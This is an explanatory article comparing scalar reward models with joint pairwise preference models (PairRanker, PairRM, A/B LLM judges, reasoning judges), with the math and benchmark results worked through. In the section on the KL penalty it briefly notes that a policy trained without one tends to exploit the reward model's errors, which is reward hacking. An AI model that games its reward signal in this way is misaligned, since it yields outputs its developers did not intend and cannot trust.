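# Preference models that compare two responses jointly

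## Scoring one response at a time and comparing two at once

A preference model predicts which of two answers to the same question a judge will prefer. Developers of large language models use preference models to turn human judgments into a training signal and to choose between answers a language model has already written. The usual kind, a scalar reward model, scores each answer separately and predicts that the judge will prefer the one with the higher score. A joint preference model takes the question and both answers and returns the probability that the judge will prefer the first answer. The two kinds train on the same data and often make the same predictions, but they differ in which preferences they can represent and how much computation they need to run.

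### Comparison data

A user gives a language model a prompt, written x, and the model returns a response, written y. Language models generate text by random sampling, so one prompt can yield many candidate responses. Comparison data records which of two candidates somebody preferred. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, which don't show whether the annotator's choice was due to the correct name, the caveat or the extra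 length.

Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one or give a calibrated mark. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", which most developers reduce to a winner and a loser. The winner only has to be better than the other response, and may be incorrect. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

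The labels are noisy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, had three to five people rate each pair and kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. It dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points.

### From verdicts to probabilities

Because judges disagree, preference models estimate the preference probability P(y ≻ y′ | x), the chance that a judge shown prompt x prefers response y to response y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the judge as a person drawn at random from the population. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, instead define the probability from the data, as the share of comparisons between y and y′ under prompt x that y won. In practice, two long responses may be compared only once, so a model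 has to estimate that share from what it learned on other pairs.

It is often handier to work with the log-odds of this probability, which this field calls the preference score:

s(y, y′) = log [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) / (1 − P(y ≻ y′ | x)) ]

A score of 0 means y and y′ are equally likely to win, and positive scores favour y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a score to the probability that y wins. A score of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, a score of 2 about 0.88 and a score of 3 about 0.95. If y wins with probability 0.73, then y′ wins with probability 0.27, so swapping the two responses should flip the sign of the score without changing its size.

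### The Bradley-Terry model

Nothing so far requires a response to have a quality of its own. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, adds that assumption. It supposes that every response has a scalar reward r(x, y), and that the preference score is the difference between two rewards:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, the first wins with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the difference is still 1. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

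One justification for the formula comes from discrete choice theory. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a judge who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking each response is exactly the one given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

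To build a scalar reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small linear layer, the scalar head, which produces one number from the network's final internal state. They then adjust the whole network to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

With rewards of 2 and 1 again, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with reward 2, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other one. The gradient on the rewards is also larger in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur, which is 0.73 in the second case and 0.27 in the first.

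Giving each response a single reward makes preferences transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The model cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), which exceeds r(C), which exceeds r(A). The probabilities for two of the pairs also determine the third. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, the model must predict that A beats C with probability 0.88, whatever the annotators said about A and C.

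Real preference data may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the logistic loss then leads to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. A developer can't tell from the fitted rewards alone whether the model fits well, and has to check them against held-out comparisons.

### Training on pairs is not the same as judging pairs

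A scalar reward model is trained on comparisons but does not directly compare responses. During training, the network scores the winning and losing responses in separate runs, each with the prompt, and only the loss combines the two scores, by subtracting one from the other. After training, the user supplies one prompt and one response and gets one score. A joint model needs both responses during training and again at inference, when somebody uses the trained model. *PaTaRM* (2025), a paper on reward-model design, describes the same asymmetry. The terminology is also confusing. Lambert's textbook, for instance, calls the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model a "preference model".

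In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued for their pairwise ranker mainly on the grounds that earlier rankers had learned from contrasts between better and worse texts, but their networks had never processed two candidates together. They thought joint processing would matter most when several strong language models answer the same instruction, because the candidates may then differ by only a few words, and even people struggle to rate such answers without seeing them side by side. This is plausible, though a good enough scalar model could register the same few words. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as evaluators, found that side-by-side comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style.

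Munos and colleagues gave a second argument, about where the training pairs come from. A scalar reward summarises how a response compares with the other responses in the dataset, so a different mix of competing responses can produce a different reward. A joint model takes the competing response as an input, so it doesn't have to average over them. The argument holds in the limit of unlimited data, and it matters only when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. If the assumption is true, Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that any mix of competing responses recovers the same preference probabilities for the pairs it covers. With limited data, a joint model will also be less reliable on pairs unlike those it trained on.

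### Three designs

The table compares the scalar head with the two main joint designs. A call is one run of the neural network.

| Design | Input to one call | Output of one call | Calls to compare N responses | Calls for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | prompt and one response | one number | N | 10 |
| Cross-encoder | prompt and both responses | one preference score | N(N − 1), every pair in both orders | 90 |
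| Embedding with a pairwise product | prompt and one response | one vector | N, then cheap arithmetic for each pair | 10 |

A cross-encoder takes the prompt and both responses as a single input. Its attention layers, which relate each word to other words in the input, can therefore link a phrase in one response to its counterpart in the other. PairRM, a small ranker from the LLM-Blender project, works this way. Each pair needs its own call to the model, so comparing ten responses in both orders takes 90 calls. Running each pair in only one order would halve that to 45, but the order of the responses can change the result. Sorting or knockout schemes need fewer calls because they skip most of the pairs.

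The embedding design is meant to keep computation low, as the scalar head does. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general preference embedding model (GPM), in which the network turns each response into a vector. A fixed formula then combines two vectors into a preference score that changes sign when they are swapped. The network never processes the two texts together, so GPM is a joint model only in its last step, but that step is enough to represent cycles.

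All three designs can fill in a comparison matrix, the table of preference scores for all ordered pairs among N candidates. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, a scalar model gives this one, where each entry is the score of the row's response against the column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose judges in fact prefer C to A, so the entry for A against C should be −1 and the entry for C against A should be +1. A joint model can output that matrix, but no choice of rewards for the three responses can produce it.

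### What the models are for

The simplest use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses to a prompt and a scoring model picks the one to keep. With a scalar reward model, this is the response with the highest score. With a joint model, choosing a winner from the comparison matrix requires a rule, such as adding up each row. Under that rule, A wins in the matrix above with a total of 3, but in the cyclic version every row adds up to 0, so there is no winner.

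Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that the selected response wins. Tuning matters because a large N makes it more likely that the selected response is one the scoring model overrates. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems in which the average score of the selected answer kept rising as N grew, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

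A second use is to label pairs for training. Some methods, most famously direct preference optimization, train a language model directly on pairs with a marked winner and loser, and a joint model can supply those marks. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from a strong language model at under one cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias. Bias is the harder problem for training because averaging over more labels does not remove it.

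The remaining use is inside the training objective itself, and it needs some more vocabulary. A policy, written π, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the highest value of

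average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Developers include it because reward models are imperfect, and without the penalty a policy tends to end up producing responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the only two possible responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 2 and 1, the best policy gives the first a probability of 0.73 when β = 1, 0.52 when β = 10, and more than 0.9999 when β = 0.1.

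This recipe calls for a reward per response, which a joint model does not supply. The model's comparisons can be converted into calibrated scalar scores, but *IRPM* (2026), a paper on reward models for reinforcement learning, counts this extra step as a drawback of pairwise judges. Munos and colleagues compare policies without using scalar scores. They draw one response from each of two policies, take the model's preference probability, and average over prompts and draws to get the chance that the first policy beats the second. Suppose response A beats response B with probability 0.73, one policy always gives A, and the other gives A or B with equal chance. Half the time both policies give A, so each wins with probability 0.5, and half the time A is compared with B. The first policy therefore wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.62. Munos and colleagues use this win probability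 as the payoff of a two-player game and train towards a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

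## Cross-encoding rankers from PairRanker to PairRM

PairRM, the small cross-encoder from the LLM-Blender project, grew out of a tool for picking the best of several machine-written summaries. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) observed in *PairReranker* that a language model's candidates often include a better text than the one it returns. They tested PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on news articles and scored its summaries with Rouge-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The candidate that PEGASUS ranked highest scored 21.48 on average, while the best of 60 candidates, chosen by comparing each with the reference, scored 33.75. A ranker that could identify the better candidates without the reference would close part of that gap.

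The three researchers built a ranker that compares candidates directly. In 2023 they adapted the design for chat models as PairRanker, one of the two parts of LLM-Blender. The other part, GenFuser, writes a new answer from the three that PairRanker ranks highest.

### From two texts to one score

PairRanker joins the prompt and the two responses into one sequence, with a marker token (source, candidate1 or candidate2) in front of each part. The sequence goes into an encoder, a transformer that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Attention in an encoder runs in both directions, so the vector at the candidate1 marker can include information about the second response, which comes later in the sequence. PairRanker uses the final vectors at the three markers to represent the prompt and the two responses, and ignores the rest.

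A small five-layer network then produces the scores. It takes the source vector joined to the candidate1 vector and returns a number, u₁. The same network, with the same weights, takes the source vector joined to the candidate2 vector and returns u₂. The model's confidence that the first response is better is

s = u₁ − u₂

Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the source vector and averaging over token vectors, and found that this arrangement worked best. If a developer trains on several measures of quality at once, the small network returns one number per measure and PairRanker averages them.

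The subtraction resembles the one in the Bradley-Terry model, but here u₁ depends on both texts. Response A might score 2 when compared with B and −1 when compared with C. Scores from different pairs need not be consistent, so PairRanker can represent a cycle of preferences.

### The training loss

For each training pair, let z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 if the first response is the better one, and the reverse if it is the worse one. The loss that Jiang and colleagues printed in the LLM-Blender paper is

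loss = −z₁ log σ(u₁) − z₂ log σ(u₂)

One of the two terms is always zero. If the first response wins, the loss is −log σ(u₁), which falls as u₁ rises but doesn't depend on u₂, the loser's score. A network could therefore bring the loss close to zero by giving every response a score of 10, which would make every comparison a tie.

The paper's appendix names the loss as binary cross-entropy, and the usual form of binary cross-entropy does have a term for the loser:

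loss = −log σ(u_winner) − log(1 − σ(u_loser))

If both scores are 10, the printed loss is about 0.00005, while the usual form gives about 10. The formula printed in the 2022 paper has a different fault. It pushes both scores up when the first response wins and is zero when the second wins. Neither printed formula rewards a network for telling the responses apart, but the trained ranker clearly could, so the most likely explanation is a notation error.

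The usual form affects the scale of the output. Suppose a judge prefers the first response with probability 0.73. The average loss is then lowest at u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, so the difference is 2, twice the preference score. Applying the logistic function to 2 gives 0.88, well above the true 0.73. This doesn't change which response wins a comparison. For probabilities, halving the difference corrects the scale, but fitting the scale on held-out comparisons is better. The logistic loss of a scalar reward model avoids the problem because it applies σ directly to the difference. Jiang and colleagues reported that they also tried ranking and squared-error losses, and settled on binary cross-entropy as good enough.

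### Labels without annotators

Jiang and colleagues labelled PairRanker's training pairs automatically rather than by hand. Each prompt came with a reference answer, and the response closer to the reference counted as the winner. They measured closeness with BARTScore, which uses the language model BART to estimate how probable one text is given another. They chose BARTScore because it agreed best with ChatGPT's judgments among the automatic measures they tried.

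Eleven candidates for a prompt make 55 pairs, or 66 with the reference answer included. Training on all of them would take much more compute, and the researchers reported that it was unnecessary because five random pairs per prompt gave decent results. They also shuffled the order within each pair to make the model's predictions less dependent on it. The 2022 version used only one pair per source text, the best candidate and the worst. The encoder was DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft model with about 400 million parameters, and training took two days on one graphics card.

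In the summarisation and translation experiments, a model fine-tuned on a set of texts generated unusually good candidates for those same texts. A ranker trained on these candidates did badly on the weaker ones at test time. To avoid this, the researchers split the training data in two, fine-tuned one copy of the model on each half, and used each copy to generate candidates for the other half.

### The MixInstruct experiment

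To test PairRanker on chat models, Jiang and colleagues built MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 instructions with reference answers, split into 100,000 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. The instructions came from four existing collections and were mostly short, with prompts averaging 20 tokens and reference answers 66. Eleven open models of the time, including Vicuna, Open Assistant and Alpaca, answered every instruction. Vicuna came first most often, but on only about 21% of instructions, so choosing a model for each instruction could help a great deal.

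ChatGPT supplied the reference ranking by comparing all 55 pairs of answers to each test instruction. For each pair, it could choose either answer as better or call both good or both bad. The answers were then ranked by their number of wins. Jiang and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT was also given the reference answers, but the prompt template they printed has no place for one.

The baselines were rankers that score each response on its own. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the response separately and measures how similar the two vectors are. SummaReranker encodes the prompt and one response together and learns to tell the best response from the others. The table also includes a selector that always picks the response with the highest BARTScore, but it couldn't be used in practice because it needs the reference answer.

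| Method | Average rank by ChatGPT (lower is better) | Chosen answer in ChatGPT's top three | Pearson correlation with ChatGPT's ranking (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29.05% | 0.00 |
| Open Assistant for every prompt | 3.90 | 51.98% | – |
| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | 57.33% | 38.49 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.54% | 41.13 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.72% | 39.89 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.12% | 46.98 |

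Open Assistant had the best average rank of any single model. PairRanker's average rank was 0.70 places better than Open Assistant's and 0.30 places better than SimCLS's. GenFuser merged PairRanker's top three answers into a new one, which improved the average rank further, to 3.01.

PairRanker was trained on BARTScore labels but agreed with ChatGPT better than BARTScore did. BARTScore scores an answer against one wording of the reference, which makes each label noisy. A ranker trained on 100,000 prompts has no reference for a new prompt, so it relies on whatever usually separates better answers from worse ones. SimCLS and SummaReranker also beat the BARTScore selector on average rank, so this benefit doesn't require processing responses jointly.

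In the same experiment, PairRanker trailed two other systems when compared with Vicuna. Its choice was at least as good as Vicuna's answer on 54.76% of prompts, compared with 55.63% for SummaReranker and 62.78% for Open Assistant alone. Jiang and colleagues put the most weight on average rank, where PairRanker leads.

### What could explain the lead

All the rankers chose among the same answers to the same prompts, and the same judge evaluated their choices. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that PairRanker as a whole worked better than SimCLS and SummaReranker, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from putting both responses into one input.

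SummaReranker is the closest comparison because it also lets attention connect the prompt with the response, but its training task is different. It learns to separate the best candidate from the rest, while PairRanker learns from pairs that can come from anywhere in the ranking. This difference alone could help PairRanker order the middle of the list. A cleaner test would give the same DeBERTa encoder a scalar head and train it with the logistic loss on the same pairs. Jiang and colleagues discussed InstructGPT's reward model, which has that design, as an example of scoring responses individually, but they reported no results for such a model.

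PairRanker also used more computation. By default it compared every pair in both orders, which takes 110 runs of the encoder for eleven answers, and then added up each answer's margins. Adding up many noisy comparisons reduces the noise, whatever the merits of each comparison. The researchers' summarisation and translation experiments give some idea of the size of this effect, because there they also tried a single pass through the candidates with far fewer comparisons:

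| Ranker | Summarisation (Rouge-1) | Chinese-English translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 44.56 | 19.29 |
| SummaReranker | 47.16 | 19.40 |
| Pairwise ranker, single pass | 47.29 | 20.36 |
| Pairwise ranker, all pairs | 47.39 | 20.47 |

In translation, the single pass kept about nine tenths of the lead over SummaReranker, so most of that lead can't come from the extra comparisons. In summarisation, it kept a little over half of an already small lead. Jiang and colleagues suggested that pairwise comparison helped more in translation because the texts are shorter and the candidates more alike. That fits their general argument, but they didn't vary text length within a single task.

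The choice of judge is another limit. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for about 93% of MixInstruct, and ChatGPT then ranked the answers, so a ranker could do well partly by learning to recognise OpenAI's style. SimCLS and SummaReranker could benefit in the same way, so this is a bigger worry for the comparison with Open Assistant than for the comparison between rankers. ChatGPT also judged answers side by side, and a ranker that does the same may be better at imitating any bias this introduces. The researchers said they couldn't afford a large human evaluation, which would have helped settle both points.

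Pairwise rankers don't always beat pointwise ones. *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (2021) compared a pointwise and a pairwise reranker in a preliminary test, using candidates from the same text generator. With up to 10 candidates, the two differed very little. With 30, the pointwise reranker did significantly better on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference. The test was small and these rankers predate PairRanker, so it is weak evidence against joint encoding in general, but it suggests that a pairwise ranker's advantage can depend on the implementation and the number of candidates.

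### PairRM

PairRanker was trained to predict closeness to a reference answer. The team uploaded its successor, PairRM, in November 2023, according to the file history of LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023). PairRM kept the architecture and the DeBERTa encoder but was trained on preference comparisons, which made it usable as a general preference model for chat.

PairRM's training data combined six public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and of WebGPT answers, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, user votes from Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback, and a set of synthetic pairs. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, which describes a smaller ranker trained on UltraFeedback, notes that a language model annotated that dataset. LLM-Blender's model card therefore isn't quite right to describe all six as human preference data, and PairRM's judgments reflect both human and AI preferences.

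PairRM also accepts longer texts. The earlier PairRanker release cut the prompt and each response to 128 tokens. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each of the two responses, or 2,048 in total. In the code that LLM-Blender published for the Hugging Face version, a shorter prompt leaves more room for the responses, so with a 100-token prompt, each response can have 974 tokens. The encoder doesn't receive text beyond the limit, so PairRM can't detect whether a long proof ends correctly or a long program is missing its last function. For a conversation of several turns, the code puts the user's messages in the prompt and each assistant's replies in its own candidate slot.

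The same page gives a worked example. For the prompt "hello!", with "hi!" as the first response and an insult as the second, the output is 1.90, and a positive number means the first response wins. For the prompt "I love you!", with "I hate you!" as the first response and "I love you, too!" as the second, the output is −1.25. If the output is read as a preference score, 1.90 would mean a 0.87 probability that the first response wins. If PairRM instead returns the difference of two scores trained with the usual binary cross-entropy, the probability is closer to 0.72.

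The model card reports how often PairRM agreed with human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. PairRM reached 59%, against 63.87% for GPT-4-0613, OpenAI's strongest model in mid-2023. Random guessing scores 34.26% on this test, so PairRM covered about 84% of the distance between guessing and GPT-4. UltraRM, a scalar reward model with 13 billion parameters, reached 56%. On two other tests PairRM was within 5 points of GPT-4 and about level with UltraRM:

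| Test | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | UltraRM (13 billion) | GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench human judgments | 59 | 56 | 63.87 |
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 84.62 | 83.71 | 88.69 |
| Auto-J pairwise test | 59.05 | 59.85 | 61.9 |

These figures were high for a model about a thirtieth of UltraRM's size. The LLM-Blender team credited the side-by-side architecture and the quality of the training data, but PairRM and UltraRM trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The tests were also fairly close to PairRM's training data. For example, the MT-Bench judgments were published by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena.

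A small ranker can look considerably better when it is tested on data similar to its training data. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* reports that a model with 184 million parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, picked the preferred response in 70% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. An older scalar model from the OpenAssistant project, more than twice its size, did so in 60%. The report cautions that this doesn't make the new model better, because only the new model was trained on UltraFeedback.

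PairRM was small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and developers soon used it to label training data. Argilla's *PairRM* component, for example, is a ready-made ranking step in a library for generating datasets.

### Results on RewardBench

Results on a broader test, *RewardBench* (2024), were much less favourable. It measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses, so guessing scores 50. Its Chat section has fairly easy pairs. Chat Hard includes trick pairs, in which the worse answer is similar in style but addresses a slightly different question. Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and helpful answers when they only sound dangerous. Reasoning is mostly code.

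| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 59.2 | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| Better-PairRM | 67.6 | 95.5 | 39.3 | 83.2 | 49.8 |
| OpenAssistant's scalar DeBERTa-v3-large | 54.3 | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

PairRM did well on ordinary chat, but it was close to chance on Chat Hard and Reasoning and worse than chance on Safety. The overall score gives half weight to a section of older test sets, where PairRM scored 69.6. Without that section, its average would be 57.9. *RewardBench* notes that PairRM had trained on the training portions of some of these older sets. ArmoRM had the highest score in the 2024 results, and newer models have since replaced all four.

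PairRM's low safety score probably reflects its training more than its design. The Hugging Face user mightbe released *Better-PairRM*, a model with the same architecture but different weights. It scored 83.2 on Safety, more than twice PairRM's score, but 13 points lower than PairRM on Chat Hard.

OpenAssistant's model is the closest thing to a control for joint encoding, because it has the same DeBERTa encoder but a scalar head. PairRM beat it by 5 points overall and by 29 on Chat Hard, where small differences between responses matter most, as the argument for joint encoding predicts. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the two models were trained on different data and scores can vary widely within one architecture. PairRM and Better-PairRM, which share an architecture, differ by 13 points on Chat Hard.

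The Reasoning result is harder to reconcile with the original argument for PairRanker. Many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, which side-by-side reading should reveal, yet PairRM scored 49.0. A likely reason is that spotting the difference is easier than knowing which version of a function works. Seeing both versions doesn't provide that knowledge, and a 400-million-parameter encoder trained mainly on summaries and chat probably has little of it.

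## Large language models trained to pick the better response

Large language models contain far more programming knowledge than PairRM's small encoder, and developers can turn one into a joint preference model without changing its architecture. They put the prompt and both responses into a text template, label each response with a letter, and train the model to generate the letter of the better one.

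### Reading a probability from one token

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for training chat models, uses a typical template. It puts CONTEXT before the prompt, RESPONSE A before the first response and RESPONSE B before the second. The training label is a single token, A or B.

At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives every token a probability. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters, Dong and colleagues take the preference probability to be

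P(y ≻ y′ | x) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over tokens that aren't valid answers, the preference probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The softmax denominator cancels out of this fraction, so the preference score is the logit of A minus the logit of B, here about 1.1. Both logits come from one run of the model over both responses, so the score need not equal the difference of two separate rewards.

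Training minimises −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. If judges choose the first response with probability 0.73, the average loss is lowest at p_A = 0.73 and p_B = 0.27. The loss therefore encourages accurate probabilities as well as correct winners. It also avoids the doubled scale that the usual binary cross-entropy would give PairRanker. A model can still overfit and become too confident on new pairs.

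### Pairwise and pointwise models on the same data

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The pairwise version read a post and two summaries and produced "A" or "B" to indicate the better summary. The pointwise version read one summary at a time and was trained to produce "Good" for the preferred summary and "Bad" for the other. Its score was the probability of "Good". On held-out comparisons, the pairwise model agreed with the human choice 73.23% of the time and the pointwise model 71.34%.

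Some of that gap may come from the labels. A good summary that lost to an excellent one is labelled "Bad", so the pointwise ranker's training is noisier than it would be with a Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs. The gap may still matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained one summariser with each ranker and had people compare each one's summaries with those of an older model trained by reinforcement learning. The summariser trained with the pairwise ranker won 66% of comparisons, and the one trained with the pointwise ranker won 56%, which was not a statistically significant lead.

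Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, used the same kind of ranker to label training data and took the probability of A directly as the preference probability. They report 73.23% accuracy on summaries. SLiC-HF reports the same figure, so this is probably the same result and not a replication. On replies from an AI assistant, their ranker reached 69.75%. Both figures may be close to the best possible. If every pair had a preference probability of 0.73, for example, a perfect model would agree with individual judges only 73% of the time.

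For Nash learning, Munos and colleagues built a preference model by prompting a T5 model as an "expert summary rater" and asking it to output 1 or 2. They applied the logistic function to the logit of one arbitrarily chosen token instead of comparing the probabilities of the two digits. Before training, the resulting number means little, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Fine-tuning on 92,820 comparisons turns the number into a preference score.

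Their scalar reward model had the same architecture and training data and also used one token's logit as its output, but it scored one summary at a time and was trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. With 3 billion parameters each, the pairwise model peaked at about 78% accuracy and the scalar model at about 76%. The test set contained only comparisons that annotators had made with high confidence, so these figures aren't comparable with those from SLiC-HF. Increasing the model size from 3 to 11 billion parameters did little to improve accuracy on this task.

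Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much wider range of prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as a pairwise model and as a scalar model on the same mixture of public datasets, for one pass each. The learning rates and batch sizes differed. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, along with the result of prompting the original model without further training:

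| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no fine-tuning | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise A/B model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The pairwise model leads the scalar model by 8.3 points on Reasoning, where PairRM had scored 49.0, and the two score similarly on the other sections. Surprisingly, the pairwise model's lead on Chat Hard is only 0.7 points with matched training data, whereas PairRM had beaten a scalar model with the same encoder by 29 points there. Most of PairRM's lead on that section may therefore have come from its data. Dong and colleagues went on to use the scalar model for training, partly because it needs less computation to rank many responses.

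### Reasoning before the verdict

An A/B model must compare the two responses in a single run, without writing out its reasoning. Other comparators write an analysis of both responses before giving a verdict. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematics from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters.

PairJudge RM checks the steps of two solutions to a problem, then labels each as correct or incorrect. It does not output a preference probability. If both solutions are labeled correct, the selection procedure picks one at random. One example problem asks for the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One solution divides 21 by 3 to get the side length and multiplies by 6, which correctly gives 42. The other multiplies 21 by 6 and incorrectly gets 126.

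The training data for PairJudge RM came from 860,000 problems, reduced to about 426,000 by removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and faulty entries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each. For problems that had both right and wrong solutions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged pairs of solutions and wrote out its reasoning. Of its 2.2 million judgments, 1.3 million labelled both solutions correctly, and 432,000 of those also passed a format check. PairJudge RM learned to reproduce the text of these 432,000 judgments. Checking against the reference answers removed judgments with wrong labels, but a correct label can still follow from faulty reasoning.

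The team used PairJudge RM in a knockout tournament to choose among 16, 32 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chosen answer was correct 73.0% of the time on average. Picking the most common answer gave 69.4%, and the best of the models that score solutions individually gave 66.3%. A pairwise Llama-3-8B model without written reasoning reached 62.4%, below all three scalar models that score whole solutions. The tournament format contributed to the 73.0% because it matches only solutions with different answers, so a common answer has more entrants and a better chance of surviving.

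In a second experiment, without the tournament, Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the pairwise model with a pointwise critic, which also writes out its reasoning but sees one solution at a time. They trained the critic on the same solutions with the same computing budget. Averaged over two test sets, the pairwise model labelled 67.3% of solutions correctly and the critic 62.3%. The pairwise model led by 7.3 percentage points on olympiad problems and 2.7 on MATH-500. Each test pair contained two different answers, so at most one could be right. A pairwise model can use this because it sees both solutions, but it would lose the advantage on pairs whose answers agree.

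### What the reasoning adds and costs

To measure the effect of reasoning alone, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two pairwise judges with the same base model and training data. The Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) writes its reasoning first, and DirectJudge gives its verdict immediately. Reinforcement learning trained RRM with a reward of +1 for picking the right response and −1 for picking the wrong one, so nobody had to supply examples of good reasoning. These are their RewardBench scores:

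| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7 billion parameters | 80.2 | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| RRM, 7 billion | 82.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| DirectJudge, 32 billion | 90.4 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| RRM, 32 billion | 91.2 | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 |

Written reasoning helped a great deal on code and mathematics for both model sizes. Elsewhere the effect was mixed. The larger model lost 4.0 points on Chat Hard, and the smaller one lost 4.8 on Safety. This may be because reasoning helps when there are steps to check but adds mostly noise when the choice depends on tone or taste.

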